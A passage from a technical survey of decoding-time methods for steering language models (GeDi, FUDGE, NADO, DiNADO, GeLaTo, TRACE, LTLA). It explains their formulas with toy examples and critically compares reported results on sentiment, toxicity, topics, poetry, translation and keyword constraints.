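| lovely | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.996 |
| tall | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.004 |
| stupid | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.000 |

At ω = 1, the insult has almost no probability, but the other two words remain possible. At ω = 30, one word has almost all the probability.

Each of the small model's training texts carries the label of the whole text from the first token onwards. The model's posterior therefore estimates how likely a text with a given beginning is to belong to the wanted class once finished, which is what the exact rule requires. But this estimate is based on how the texts in its training data end. A small model trained on film reviews estimates how film reviews usually turn out, although GPT-2 may be generating a different kind of text, such as a novel.

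The method also requires the two models to share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If one model treats "stupidly" as a single token and the other splits it in two, their probabilities refer to different candidates and GeDi can't multiply them. GPT-2 models of different sizes use the same tokenizer, so they can be combined.

### Length normalisation and filtering

The plain formula fails on longer texts. Krause and colleagues found that it often gave every candidate a posterior close to 0 or 1. In the blog post's example, a difference of 0.5 per token adds up to 4 after eight tokens, which already makes the positive class 98% likely. After a hundred tokens it adds up to 50, and no single word can noticeably shift the result. Every candidate then has a posterior of almost exactly 1, so multiplying by it no longer steers the text.

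Their remedy is to divide the exponent by the length of the text, t:

p(a | s, w) ≈ P(a) q(s, w | a)^(α/t) / Σ P(c) q(s, w | c)^(α/t)

The sum runs over the two classes c. Here α is a scale that the small model learns in training, unlike the α in PPLM. With α = 1, the example sentence has a 62% chance of being positive, and so does a hundred-token text with the same average difference.

But the normalisation also makes a single word change the posterior less as the text grows, because each token counts for only 1/t of the total. Suppose the text so far is neutral, α is 1 and ω is 30. A word that is three times as likely in the wanted class as in the unwanted one gains a factor of about 5 over a neutral word at the tenth token, but only about 1.2 at the hundredth. This is one reason GeDi can use values of ω that would be far too large for a single word.

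GeDi also removes some candidate tokens. It ranks the tokens by their posterior and keeps them from the top down until they hold at least a share ρ of the steered probability, so that some reasonably likely tokens remain even when every token has a low posterior. It also keeps any other token whose posterior is above a second threshold, τ, so that a good enough token isn't removed merely because others rank higher. It then sets the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and rescales those of the tokens it kept.

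With ω = 1, ρ = 0.2 and τ = 0.6 in the toy vocabulary, "lovely" alone meets the first requirement. The filter also keeps "tall", because its posterior of 0.64 exceeds τ, and removes "stupid". The final probabilities are 0.66 for "lovely" and 0.34 for "tall". Raising τ to 0.8 would leave only "lovely".

Bayes' rule does not determine these values, so Krause and colleagues chose ω = 30, ρ = 0.2 and τ = 0.8 by hand and used them for most of their experiments. The detoxification guide needed different settings because it tended to end texts early, sometimes in the middle of a sentence. An unfinished text can always become toxic later, so a classifier's probability that a text is clean can be highest once the text has ended. They fixed the early endings by adding a constant bias towards the non-toxic class and raising τ to compensate.

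### Training the small model to discriminate

A model that predicts text well doesn't necessarily classify it well. Most words in a review are about as likely in a favourable one as in a hostile one, so a model can reduce its prediction loss considerably without learning much about the difference. Earlier research had found that classifiers of this generative kind are usually less accurate than ordinary ones when training data is plentiful. Krause and colleagues therefore trained the small model on a mixture of two losses:

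L = λ L_g + (1 − λ) L_d

The generative loss L_g is the usual loss for predicting each token given the correct code. The discriminative loss L_d is the negative log probability of the correct class for the whole text, computed with the length-normalised formula.

For the example sentence, L_g is 2.4 and L_d is −log 0.62, or about 0.47. If the loss with the wrong code rose from 2.9 to 3.4, L_g wouldn't change, but L_d would fall to 0.31. Minimizing L_d therefore trains the model to predict the text badly when the code is wrong. At λ = 1 the training is purely generative. Krause and colleagues used 0.6 for sentiment and toxicity and 0.8 for topics.

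Mixed training made the small models more accurate as classifiers but worse at predicting text. In the sentiment test, it affected steering less than one would expect.

### Sentiment without the film reviews

For this test they trained the small model on IMDb film reviews and generated continuations of 50 passages from the beginnings of book chapters. Hired annotators rated from 1 to 5 how positive each text was and how much it resembled a book, and marked whether it looked like a film review. In the table, paired figures are for the positive and negative versions.

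| Method | Positivity when steered positive | Positivity when steered negative | Book-likeness | Judged a film review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi, λ = 0.6 | 3.65 | 1.98 | 4.19 / 4.02 | 2% / 7% |
| GeDi, λ = 1 | 3.85 | 1.85 | 4.11 / 3.62 | 2% / 16% |
| Small model alone, λ = 0.6 | 3.36 | 2.15 | 2.92 / 2.68 | 61% / 65% |
| Small model alone, λ = 1 | 3.13 | 2.50 | 2.86 / 2.84 | 55% / 63% |
| PPLM on GPT-2 XL | 3.53 | 2.62 | 4.14 / 3.96 | 3% / 2% |
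| CTRL | 2.86 | 2.90 | 3.81 / 3.64 | 10% / 4% |

Unsteered GPT-2 XL scored 3.18 for positivity and 4.18 for book-likeness, and the annotators took 3% of its texts for film reviews.

When the small model wrote the text itself, it turned most of the book openings into film reviews. In one opening, two visitors named Jennifer and Bella arrive at an office. The small model continued it with remarks about a film starring Jennifer Aniston. When the small model instead guided GPT-2 XL, the continuation had the characters plan a trip to New York, where "everyone is just so kind and happy".

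The difference arises because GeDi compares the small model's probabilities under the two codes, so whatever the two classes have in common cancels. Suppose that after some opening the small model gives "cinematic" a probability of 0.02 with either code. If it generated the text itself, it would use the word one time in fifty. In the Bayes calculation, the equal values give the word the same posterior as any other neutral word, so how often it appears depends on GPT-2 XL's own probability.

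The cancellation is imperfect. With purely generative training, 16% of the texts steered towards negativity still looked like film reviews, perhaps because some film vocabulary is more common in hostile reviews than in friendly ones and so doesn't cancel. The method can't separate the intended attribute from other differences between the two sets of training texts, which for toxicity could include dialect.

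Mixed training seems to have reduced this leakage, since the figure was 7% at λ = 0.6. It also gave the small model better control of sentiment when it generated text by itself. But it didn't strengthen the steering of GPT-2 XL. The purely generative guide moved sentiment further in both the positive and negative directions, by 0.2 and 0.13 points respectively, though with only 50 texts per condition these small gaps may be noise. Either way, the ratings don't support the blog post's claim that mixed training helps the models "guide generation towards an attribute more effectively".

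GeDi's advantage over PPLM was also concentrated on one side. It was 0.12 points for positive texts and 0.64 for negative ones.

Because GPT-2 XL still generates the text, the output can draw on knowledge that the guide lacks. Given an opening about a machine-learning paper, GPT-2 XL produced a favourable passage that correctly described the researcher Andrew Ng as a professor at Stanford. The passage also included an invented quotation from him praising the paper.

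### The toxicity test

Krause and colleagues trained the detoxification guide on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments from the Jigsaw dataset. For prompts, they took openings of at least 30 characters from other toxic comments in the same dataset. They kept only those that a separate classifier could not label confidently, hoping these would provoke aggressive text without being openly toxic. Annotators rated 100 texts from each model for toxicity, from 1 (non-toxic) to 3 (toxic), and for linguistic quality, from 1 to 4.

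| Model | Toxicity (1–3) | Linguistic quality (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.45 | 3.23 |
| GeDi, λ = 0.6 | 1.17 | 3.44 |
| GeDi, λ = 1 | 1.13 | 3.25 |

Since the scale starts at 1, average toxicity above the minimum fell from 0.45 to 0.17, or by about 60%. The averages don't show how many texts were toxic. Out of 100 texts, unsteered GPT-2 XL could have written anywhere from about 23 fully toxic ones to about 45 mildly toxic ones. For GeDi with λ = 0.6, the range is from about 9 fully toxic texts to about 17 mildly toxic ones. The improvement in quality was borderline significant (p = 0.05), so the safe conclusion is that GeDi didn't damage the text under these conditions.

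However, the test conditions were favourable. In all their main experiments, Krause and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, with a repetition penalty. This produces only one continuation per prompt, so the test can't detect toxic text that would appear once in 25 random samples, which expected maximum toxicity is designed to catch. The prompts also closely resembled the guide's training data, so the result provides little evidence about other kinds of toxic writing.

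GeDi sometimes avoided toxicity by changing the subject. Given the prompt "You should just kill", GPT-2 XL continued with "yourself". With GeDi, it continued with "this one" and went on to discuss spreadsheets for assigning players to sports teams.

The version that Krause and colleagues published in November 2021 extended the detoxification experiments to GPT-3. They report that GeDi made both GPT-2 and GPT-3 significantly less toxic while keeping the text fluent.

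### Topics, including unseen ones

Sentiment has two classes, but there are many possible topics. Krause and colleagues turned topic classification into a yes-or-no question by prefixing each training text with a topic name and the code "true" if the topic fitted or "false" if it didn't. A sports report might appear once as "true sports" and once as "false business". To steer towards sports, GeDi contrasts "true sports" with "false sports", so it needs only two passes however many topics there are.

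The guide was trained on half of AG News, a collection of news articles sorted into four topics. The prompts were openings of other news stories, many of which had nothing to do with the requested topic. Annotators rated 100 texts per topic from each model, scoring relevance from 1 to 5 and quality from 1 to 4.

| Topic | Relevance, GPT-2 XL | Relevance, GeDi | Quality, GPT-2 XL | Quality, GeDi |
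|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1.95 | 4.41 | 3.44 | 3.21 |
| Science and technology | 1.97 | 3.45 | 3.63 | 3.58 |
| Sports | 1.31 | 3.81 | 3.49 | 3.44 |
| World | 2.75 | 3.99 | 3.44 | 3.39 |

Quality fell slightly for every topic, and most for business, where the gain in relevance was nearly the largest. With mixed training at λ = 0.8, 74% of texts matched the requested topic, compared with 61% for purely generative training, according to a classifier trained on the other half of the articles. The guide has to learn how a topic's name relates to the words of an article, and training it only to predict the next word may not teach this well enough.

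Having learned that relation, the guide could also apply it to names it had never seen as topics. A user could type "space", "climate", "education" or "cars" and get text on that subject, although the guide had trained on only four topics for several hours on one graphics card. Krause and colleagues attribute this to the word vectors the guide inherited from GPT-2, which already place related words near each other. The new topics worked well after short neutral openings like "In a shocking finding" but less well after long ones, and the researchers tried only single-token names. The 2020 version gives sample texts as evidence but no ratings. The published version reports the same ability in a guide trained on three topics.

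### Other researchers' tests

Two later papers tested GeDi with random sampling instead of greedy decoding, and the text was worse in both. Both papers propose competing methods and may not have used GeDi's best settings.

*Attribute Alignment* (2021), which steers GPT-2 by training a small network to turn an attribute's name into extra entries in the key-value cache, also tested GeDi. Its sentiment experiments used short film-review sentences as training data and 15 varied prompts from the PPLM paper, such as "Once upon a time". A classifier found the requested sentiment in only 40.0% of GeDi's texts, compared with 49.2% for unsteered GPT-2, and human judges gave GeDi 2.18 out of 5. GeDi could steer text from prompts close to its training data, such as "The book", but not from the more varied set. It did much better on topics, where the classifier found the requested topic in 91.6% of its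 texts, compared with 25.4% for GPT-2, and the human score was 4.75. Diversity fell in both tests, with Dist-1 dropping from 0.49 to 0.36 for sentiment and to 0.28 for topics.

*Attribute Alignment* also independently tests whether the training domain cancels out. Its classifier rated GeDi's texts as 26.3% likely to come from the film-review data, compared with 18.3% for plain GPT-2 and 92.2% for a GPT-2 fine-tuned on the reviews. So most of the domain cancels out, even where GeDi fails to control sentiment.

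In *Air-Decoding*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2023) obtained the opposite result for sentiment. They ran the public GeDi code on a medium-sized GPT-2, and 94.2% of the texts had the requested sentiment. But perplexity was 169.9, and human judges rated fluency at 2.60 out of 5, compared with 3.56 for PPLM, whose accuracy was only 69.1%. The two papers used different prompts and classifiers, and probably different control strengths, which may account for much of the disagreement.

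Zhong and colleagues explain the loss of fluency with the prompt "The painting". Suppose the positive model gives "good" a probability of 0.1 and "of" 0.03, while the negative model gives them 0.01 and 0.05. The posteriors are then 0.91 for "good" and 0.375 for "of". At a control strength of ω = 1, this favours "good" by a factor of 2.4, which GPT-2's higher probability for "of" can easily outweigh. At ω = 5 the factor is about 84, enough to produce "The painting good". Because a grammatical word carries no sentiment, its posterior stays near or below one half, and a high control strength can suppress it almost as much as an unwanted word. Zhong and colleagues found that fluency stays tolerable up to a critical strength and then falls quickly.

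Length normalisation weakens this effect later in a text but does little over the first few words. The survey *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2024) describes one response, a small regulator called CAT-PAW that varies the strength with position to reduce incoherence and repetition. Zhong and colleagues considered it inadequate at high strengths and instead compressed the class probabilities, replacing each probability q with −1/ln q before applying Bayes' rule. In their example the posteriors become 0.67 and 0.46, so at ω = 5 "good" gains a factor of only about 6 over "of". Their complete method, which also replaced the separately trained guide with short learned prefixes for GPT-2 itself, reached 96.8% accuracy at a perplexity of 26.7.

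## FUDGE and NADO: predicting whether the finished text will comply

FUDGE (Future Discriminators for Generation) uses a classifier that directly outputs the chance that the finished text will have the attribute, whereas GeDi compares a small language model's probabilities under two control codes. Yang and Klein, at the University of California, Berkeley, tested FUDGE on poetry, topics and translation. NADO, which a group in Los Angeles published in 2022, adds a theory of what the steered distribution should be and how classifier errors affect it.

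### Judging a text before its end

In an example from Yang and Klein, FUDGE has to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "I fear". The second line must have exactly ten syllables and end with a rhyme. It begins "for this shall be the end. That's", which is seven syllables. The word "clear" would rhyme, but it would come two syllables too early. FUDGE continues with "pretty clear", which puts the rhyme on the tenth syllable.

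Although "pretty" neither rhymes nor completes the line, a classifier that predicts the finished line can favour it, because it leaves room for one more syllable and many lines that continue this way can still end in a rhyme. A classifier that scores only the text so far would have no basis for favouring it. The same effect occurs with topics. One FUDGE passage about space introduced "a mysterious ship" and then mentioned Earth. "Ship" wasn't on the list of space words used for steering, but it made "Earth", which was on the list, more likely to follow.

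Yang and Klein train such a classifier by labelling every prefix of a text with the outcome of the whole text. A text of 30 tokens gives 30 training examples, from its first token alone to the full text. If "My new neighbour is tall and ugly" counts as unfriendly, the prefix "My new neighbour is tall" is also labelled unfriendly, although nothing in it is unfriendly. If another text begins with the same words but counts as friendly, the prefix also appears with the opposite label.

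The method depends on these conflicting labels. If 40 out of 100 texts that begin with a certain prefix turn out friendly, a classifier minimises its average log loss on that prefix by outputting 0.4. It learns the chance that the text will turn out friendly without having to sum over the possible endings. Long prefixes rarely occur twice, so in practice the classifier has to generalise from similar ones.

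### One decoding step

At each step, FUDGE appends each of the base model's 200 most likely tokens to the text separately, and the classifier scores the 200 results. FUDGE then multiplies each token's base probability by its score, rescales the products to add up to 1, and draws a token.

In the toy vocabulary, let the attribute be friendliness, which is a stricter requirement than an absence of toxicity.

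| Next word | Base probability | Chance that the finished text is friendly | Product | Steered probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lovely | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| tall | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| stupid | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The products add up to 0.59, and the program divides by this total. The total is also the chance that the unsteered base model would write a friendly text after "My new neighbour is", a fact that NADO uses.

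The classifiers are small, with three layers of 300 units each. Most are LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text one token at a time. Like GeDi's guide, they must use the base model's tokenizer. Considering only 200 tokens is an approximation, but it seems to reduce performance only slightly. In the topic test below, doubling the number to 400 raised the success score only from 0.59 to 0.61.

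FUDGE as published has no parameter for control strength like GeDi's ω. A user could multiply the classifier's logits by a constant to steer harder, but Yang and Klein chose not to because the result would no longer follow Bayes' rule.

### Couplets and the independence assumption

For the poetry test, Yang and Klein gave the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and had it write the second. A rule-based checker accepted a line if it was in iambic pentameter (ten syllables, with every second one stressed), rhymed with the first line and ended a sentence.

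FUDGE trained a separate predictor for each requirement on ten million passages written by GPT-2. Almost none contained a correct couplet, but each predictor needed examples only of its own requirement. During generation, FUDGE adds the three predictors' log-probabilities to the base model's logits, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.

Multiplying the probabilities for separate requirements is valid only if the requirements are independent given the text so far. Suppose that after some prefix half of all endings rhyme and half have the right metre. FUDGE would estimate that a quarter have both, which is correct if the two properties are independent. But the true share is one half if the endings that rhyme are exactly those with the right metre, and zero if no ending has both. An error that is the same for every candidate token cancels when the program rescales the probabilities,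 so the assumption does harm only when the dependence differs from token to token. Independence is fairly plausible for metre, rhyme and sentence endings.

| Method | Success | Grammaticality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0 | 0.52 | 44.3 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 55.8 |
| PPLM | 0 | 0.54 | 60.8 |
| FUDGE | 0.44 | 0.44 | 70.9 |
| Shakespeare | 0.45 | 0.29 | 333.8 |

FUDGE succeeded twice as often as fine-tuning, though its lines were less probable and somewhat less grammatical than plain GPT-2's. It nearly tied with Shakespeare because the checker was strict, rejecting loose rhymes, syllables a reader would run together, and words missing from a modern pronouncing dictionary.

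PPLM's score of zero may be due to what its predictors took as input rather than how far ahead they predicted. Yang and Klein gave PPLM predictors for the same three requirements, but these used GPT-2's last layer, whereas FUDGE's used the text itself. PPLM's metre and rhyme predictors were very poor, perhaps because that layer doesn't hold the information in an accessible form. Yang and Klein point out that a system like *Hafez*, which can rule out any word that breaks the metre, could get every couplet right. They wanted a method that learns from examples because such rules aren't available for attributes like formality.

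### Topics

The topic test used PPLM's seven word lists and 20 openings, with three 80-token passages for each combination. Here the predictor estimates whether a given word will appear later in the text. Requiring every word on a list to appear would be absurd, so FUDGE adds a scaled-down sum to each token's logit:

(λ/N) Σ log p(wⱼ appears later | s, w)

N is the number of words on the list, wⱼ is one of them, and λ is roughly the number of listed words that should appear. Yang and Klein set λ to 4. The independence assumption is weaker here, as they acknowledge, since a text that mentions a planet, for instance, is more likely than others to mention an orbit.

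Counting the listed words would reward a program for merely repeating them, so Yang and Klein made a hidden list of closely related words and counted how many different ones appeared in each passage. FUDGE averaged 0.59 of these words per passage, PPLM 0.48 and plain GPT-2 0.22. The difference between FUDGE and PPLM was barely significant (p = 0.04).

The difference is much larger in the human ratings. Raters compared FUDGE with one other method at a time, judging whether each passage was on topic and how fluent it was.

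| Compared with | On topic, other method | On topic, FUDGE | Fluency (1–5), other method | Fluency (1–5), FUDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 16% | 78% | 4.11 | 4.30 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 24% | 76% | 3.95 | 4.22 |
| Weighted decoding | 49% | 75% | 2.50 | 4.21 |
| PPLM | 45% | 74% | 4.05 | 4.16 |

Yang and Klein rated passages that PPLM's developers had supplied. They left out reranking, which had added little to topic control in the original PPLM study. FUDGE generated all 420 passages within 15 minutes, while PPLM took a few hours on the same hardware.

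The row for weighted decoding is the best evidence that looking ahead matters, since that method used the same word lists but only gave listed words a fixed bonus at the next step. It often got stuck repeating them. In a trial run with a list of fantasy words, doubling the bonus from 4 to 8 raised the number of listed words per passage from 0.57 to 1.90, but Dist-1 fell from 0.33 to 0.04. Perplexity also fell, from 34.7 to 14.5, which would normally suggest better text.

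FUDGE can also steer too strongly. Raising λ from 4 to 8 increased the hidden-word count from 0.59 to 0.76 but raised perplexity from 40.7 to 56.5.

### Formality in translation

The third test used recorded Spanish conversations, which are full of hesitations and repetitions. The base model was Marian, a pretrained Spanish–English translation model, and the attribute was formality. Yang and Klein used BLEU to measure how much the translations overlapped, in words and short phrases, with reference translations that people had rewritten to be more fluent. A separate classifier scored formality between 0 and 1.

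| Method | BLEU | Formality |
|---|---|---|
| Marian | 16.98 | 0.45 |
| Marian, then a style-transfer model | 7.87 | 0.96 |
| Marian with FUDGE | 17.96 | 0.51 |
| Marian fine-tuned on the conversations | 22.03 | 0.41 |
| Fine-tuned Marian with FUDGE | 22.18 | 0.48 |

The style-transfer model rewrote finished translations and made nearly all of them formal, but it lost much of their meaning. FUDGE kept the meaning but raised formality by only 0.06 or 0.07, and many of its changes were small, such as capitalising the first word of a sentence. FUDGE's predictor was trained on outside English sentences about entertainment and music rather than on Marian's own translations. This choice of training data became the main point of dispute with NADO.

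### NADO: the distribution that steering should aim for

Meng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle*, assume an oracle, a program that checks a finished text y and returns C(y) = 1 if it satisfies the requirement and 0 if it doesn't. Their goal is a steered distribution q* that gives no probability to texts that fail and otherwise stays as close as possible to the base model's distribution p.

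Let R(s) be the chance that the base model, continuing from s, will produce a text that satisfies the oracle, and let R be this chance before the first token. The solution for whole texts is

q*(y) = p(y) C(y) / R

This is the distribution that rejection sampling would produce. For single tokens it becomes

q*(w | s) = p(w | s) · R(s, w) / R(s)

In the toy example, R(s) is 0.59. The multipliers R(s, w) / R(s) are 0.9/0.59, 0.4/0.59 and 0.1/0.59, or about 1.53, 0.68 and 0.17, and they give the same steered probabilities as before. FUDGE and NADO therefore aim at the same distribution. Multiplying the token formula over a whole text gives the first formula, because the R in each step's numerator cancels the R in the next step's denominator, leaving only C(y) from the last numerator and R from the first denominator.

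Meng and colleagues write that q* minimises KL(p‖q), but this can't be right. KL(p‖q) is the sum of p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)] over all texts y. Every permitted q gives zero probability to texts that fail, so if the base model can produce such a text, the sum is infinite for every permitted q and minimising it can't single out q*.

The formula is correct for the divergence in the other direction. On texts that satisfy the oracle, p(y) = R q*(y), and substituting this gives

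KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)] = KL(q‖q*) − log R

The last term doesn't depend on q, and KL(q‖q*) reaches its minimum of zero when q = q*. The smallest possible divergence is therefore −log R, or 0.53 in the toy example. The slip doesn't affect the method, which uses only the formula for q*.

Meng and colleagues also solve a softer version, in which a share r of the texts must satisfy the oracle. With r = 0.8, the toy probabilities would be 0.63, 0.25 and 0.11, so "stupid" would remain an option. When r is below 1, both directions of the divergence give this solution, which may be how the slip arose. Their experiments use only the strict version.

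### Training on the base model's own samples

Because R(s) can't be computed exactly, Meng and colleagues train an auxiliary network to estimate it from texts that the base model has written. The oracle labels each finished text, and the label applies to all of its prefixes, as in FUDGE. The network outputs an estimate for every possible next token in one pass, so the program doesn't have to score 200 candidates separately. A decoding step takes at most about twice as long as with the base model alone.

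The NADO paper argues that earlier methods, including FUDGE, lose quality because they multiply probabilities estimated from different data. This criticism applies to FUDGE's formality predictor but not to its couplet and topic predictors, which, like NADO, were trained on the base model's samples.

Sampling from the base model works badly when its texts rarely satisfy the oracle, because nearly all the labels are then zero. In such cases Meng and colleagues sample from a partly trained version of the steered model, which succeeds more often. They weight each text by its probability under the base model divided by its probability under the steered one, so that the average loss still corresponds to the base model.

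The true R also obeys a consistency condition:

Σ p(w | s) R(s, w) = R(s)

The chance of success now must equal the average chance after the next token, just as 0.45, 0.12 and 0.02 add up to 0.59. A trained network meets this condition only approximately, so Meng and colleagues add a penalty for violating it. In reinforcement learning terms, R is a value function and the condition is its Bellman equation. Later methods such as controlled decoding develop this connection.

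They justify the penalty with two error bounds. Suppose every estimate is within a factor δ of the true R, and let q be the distribution that results from using the estimates. For texts of L tokens, they prove that

KL(q*‖q) < (2L + 2) ln δ

If the estimates also satisfy the consistency condition exactly, the bound becomes

KL(q*‖q) < 2 ln δ

For 20 tokens and estimates within 10% of the truth (δ = 1.1), the first bound is 4.0 and the second is 0.19. The first grows with length because each step's rescaling can introduce an error of up to δ². Consistent estimates need no rescaling, so the errors in the middle cancel and only those at the two ends remain.

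Both bounds assume the factor holds for every prefix. The assumption fails once a requirement becomes impossible to meet, because the true chance is then zero while the network's estimate is still slightly positive. NADO therefore can't guarantee compliance. The penalty seems to help in practice. Without it, the steered model still included the required words after long training, but its sentence quality was less stable.

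### Required words and translation again

Meng and colleagues' main test required the model to use given words. In CommonGen, a benchmark of everyday scenes, the model must write a sentence that uses a few given concepts, such as "bed", "look" and "sit", in any order and form. Two other tests, built from Yelp reviews and news, fixed the order and exact form of the words. In one condition, the base model was a GPT-2 Large fine-tuned to write from the keywords. In the other, it had never received keywords, so only NADO could steer the text toward them. Coverage is the share of required words that appear, and BLEU-4 measures overlap with reference sentences in phrases of up to four words.

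| Test | Base model receives the words | Coverage, base → NADO | BLEU-4, base → NADO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonGen | yes | 87.0% → 97.1% | 23.5 → 30.8 |
| CommonGen | no | 8.5% → 96.1% | 3.9 → 26.2 |
| Yelp | yes | 91.2% → 96.7% | 4.8 → 6.0 |
| Yelp | no | 5.4% → 95.6% | 0.4 → 5.4 |
| News | yes | 74.0% → 91.9% | 3.4 → 4.5 |
| News | no | 0.9% → 92.3% | 0.8 → 4.7 |

Much of the large gain for base models without keywords comes from a warm-up stage, in which the auxiliary network first learns to make sentences that satisfy the constraint likely. On CommonGen, the warm-up alone raised coverage from 8.5% to 79.7% and BLEU-4 from 3.9 to 20.9. Human judges found a smaller improvement in the condition with keywords, where their overall rating rose from 2.37 to 2.47 out of 3, compared with 2.56 for sentences written by people.

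Specialised methods remained competitive when the required words had a fixed order. InsNet, which starts from those words and inserts text around them, had perfect coverage on the Yelp and news tests, and its BLEU-4 of 5.0 on news was slightly higher than NADO's. On CommonGen, where the words can change order and form, its BLEU-4 was only 18.7.

In the translation test, NADO reached a BLEU score of 21.04 and a formality of 0.53, compared with 17.96 and 0.51 for FUDGE. Meng and colleagues attribute the gain to training on the base model's samples, but their experiment doesn't isolate that cause. NADO's network also took the Spanish source as input and was trained on translations of 10,000 sentences from the conversations, while FUDGE's predictor was trained only on English from another domain. Training on the conversations can matter a great deal, since fine-tuning Marian on them had raised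 BLEU to 22.03 without any steering. Meng and colleagues also note that NADO tended to remove words like "uh" and "gonna", so the formality classifier may have been rewarding superficial features.

### DiNADO

In *DiNADO*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) traced a flaw in the warm-up stage to the scale of R. During warm-up the network learns only from the steered probabilities, which don't change if every R is multiplied by the same number. In the toy example, estimates of 0.45, 0.2 and 0.05 give the same distribution as 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. Training therefore has infinitely many equally good solutions, most of which are wrong estimates of the chance of success.

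DiNADO separates each estimate into a relative score for each token and a common scale. Lu and colleagues tried three versions. DiNADO-Hard calculates the scale from the consistency condition, so the condition always holds. Although preferable in theory, it did worse than ordinary NADO, with a BLEU of 28.9 against 30.8 on CommonGen's development set. If the first estimate is too high, it can push later ones above 1, which is impossible for a probability. DiNADO-Soft learns the scale and keeps the penalty, and it scored 31.6.

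DiNADO-Merge fine-tunes the base model itself, either fully or with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights. It computes the relative scores by comparing the fine-tuned model's probabilities with the original's. The finished model needs no auxiliary network and runs at normal speed, but the method gives up the fixed base weights that defined this family. DiNADO-Merge scored 34.3 with reranking and 32.3 without.

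NADO had used 32 samples for each set of keywords. Lu and colleagues also reduced the number needed by collecting distinct samples and weighting them by their probability under the base model. With four samples per set, DiNADO-Soft covered 96.7% of the required words, compared with 87.4% for NADO.

### Exact look-ahead with a simpler model

FUDGE and NADO estimate a sum over endings under the base model. In *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*, Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023) introduced GeLaTo, which replaces the base model in that sum with a hidden Markov model, a model simple enough to compute the sum exactly. At each step, the hidden Markov model moves to a new hidden state with a probability that depends only on the current state, then draws a token with a probability that depends only on the new state. Once the current state is known, earlier text has no further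 influence on what follows.

GeLaTo trains the hidden Markov model on samples from the base model. It then steers with

p(w | s, a) ∝ p(w | s) · h(a | s, w)

where p(w | s) comes from the base model and h(a | s, w) is the hidden Markov model's exact chance that the requirement will be met. The base model supplies the fluency and the simpler model supplies the look-ahead. Zhang and colleagues justify the combination by assuming that meeting the requirement is independent of the sentence's quality, given the text so far. They consider this reasonable when the base model hasn't been trained on the keywords and use a different formula when it has.

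For required words, the program works backwards from the maximum length. For every hidden state and every set of words still missing, it calculates the chance that all of those words will appear in the remaining space. If a token would make the requirement impossible to meet, h is exactly zero and the program can't choose that token. GeLaTo's texts therefore always contain the required words, even when the hidden Markov model imitates the base model poorly. GeLaTo also needs no retraining for a new set of words or a different kind of requirement. On CommonGen's development set, it scored 32.5 without reranking, slightly more than DiNADO-Merge, with 100% coverage. Ctrl-G, from 2024, extends the approach to any rule that a finite automaton can check. An automaton processes the text token by token and tracks a limited number of conditions, such as which words have appeared or how long the text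 is.

Toxicity has no such rule. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, give every token a weight between 0 and 1 and estimate the chance that a text is non-toxic as the product of its tokens' weights. The sum over endings then remains exact. Write E(z, n) for the expected product of the weights of the next n tokens when the current state is z. It follows from the value for n − 1:

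E(z, n) = Σ p(z′ | z) m(z′) E(z′, n − 1)

Here z′ is the next state, m(z′) is the average weight of the tokens drawn in that state, and E(z, 0) = 1.

For example, suppose a model has two states, calm and angry. Harmless words have a weight of 1 and insults 0.1. Insults make up 1% of the words in the calm state and 20% in the angry one, so the average weights are 0.991 and 0.82. At each new token, the calm state has a 90% chance of continuing and the angry state an 80% chance. With one token left, E is 0.97 from the calm state and 0.85 from the angry one. With 20 left, the values are 0.37 and 0.25, so a token that indicates the calm state gains a factor of about 1.5 over one that indicates the angry state. The calculation takes 20 short rounds, which would be enough to cover all 10^94 endings possible with GPT-2's vocabulary. The program can do these rounds once in advance, which is why TRACE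 adds only about 10% to decoding time.

The weights are a serious simplification, since multiplying them penalizes "stupid" as much in "stupidly generous" as in an insult. But training is very quick, and Weng and colleagues fitted weights for the styles of 76 fictional characters in about three seconds each.

A hidden Markov model also retains little of the earlier text. In *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2026) use the opening "they fired the coach after just one", where "season" is a likely next word. Replacing "coach" with "employee" hardly changed the hidden Markov model's predictions. They prove that the number of states limits how much information the model can carry from the earlier text to its continuation. The limit is 12 bits for 4,096 states, a typical size.

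LTLA uses the base model to encode the earlier text. A single linear layer turns GPT-2's last hidden vector into probabilities for the hidden Markov model's states, and the hidden Markov model then predicts the continuation as before. This reduced the perplexity of predicted continuations by 10–15%. It also raised BLEU-4 on CommonGen from 29.0 to 32.1, and the outputs still contained every required word.

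The gain in detoxification was much smaller. Yidou-Weng and colleagues tested GPT-2 Large on RealToxicityPrompts and included DPO, which fine-tunes a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Dist-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.385 | 25.4% | 25.57 | 0.87 |
| DPO | 0.180 | 2.6% | 21.59 | 0.76 |
| TRACE | 0.163 | 1.6% | 29.83 | 0.85 |
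| LTLA | 0.152 | 1.5% | 29.81 | 0.85 |

LTLA cut toxicity probability from 25.4% to 1.5% and added 14% to decoding time. The appendix labels these figures as probabilities, though the main text calls them average toxicity in one place and maximum toxicity in another. TRACE had already achieved nearly all of this reduction without the neural reader. Since TRACE's classifier only multiplies word weights, the result suggests that much of what Perspective API scores as toxic depends on individual words. Perspective also scored the output after supplying the labels in RealToxicityPrompts, on which the classifier was trained.

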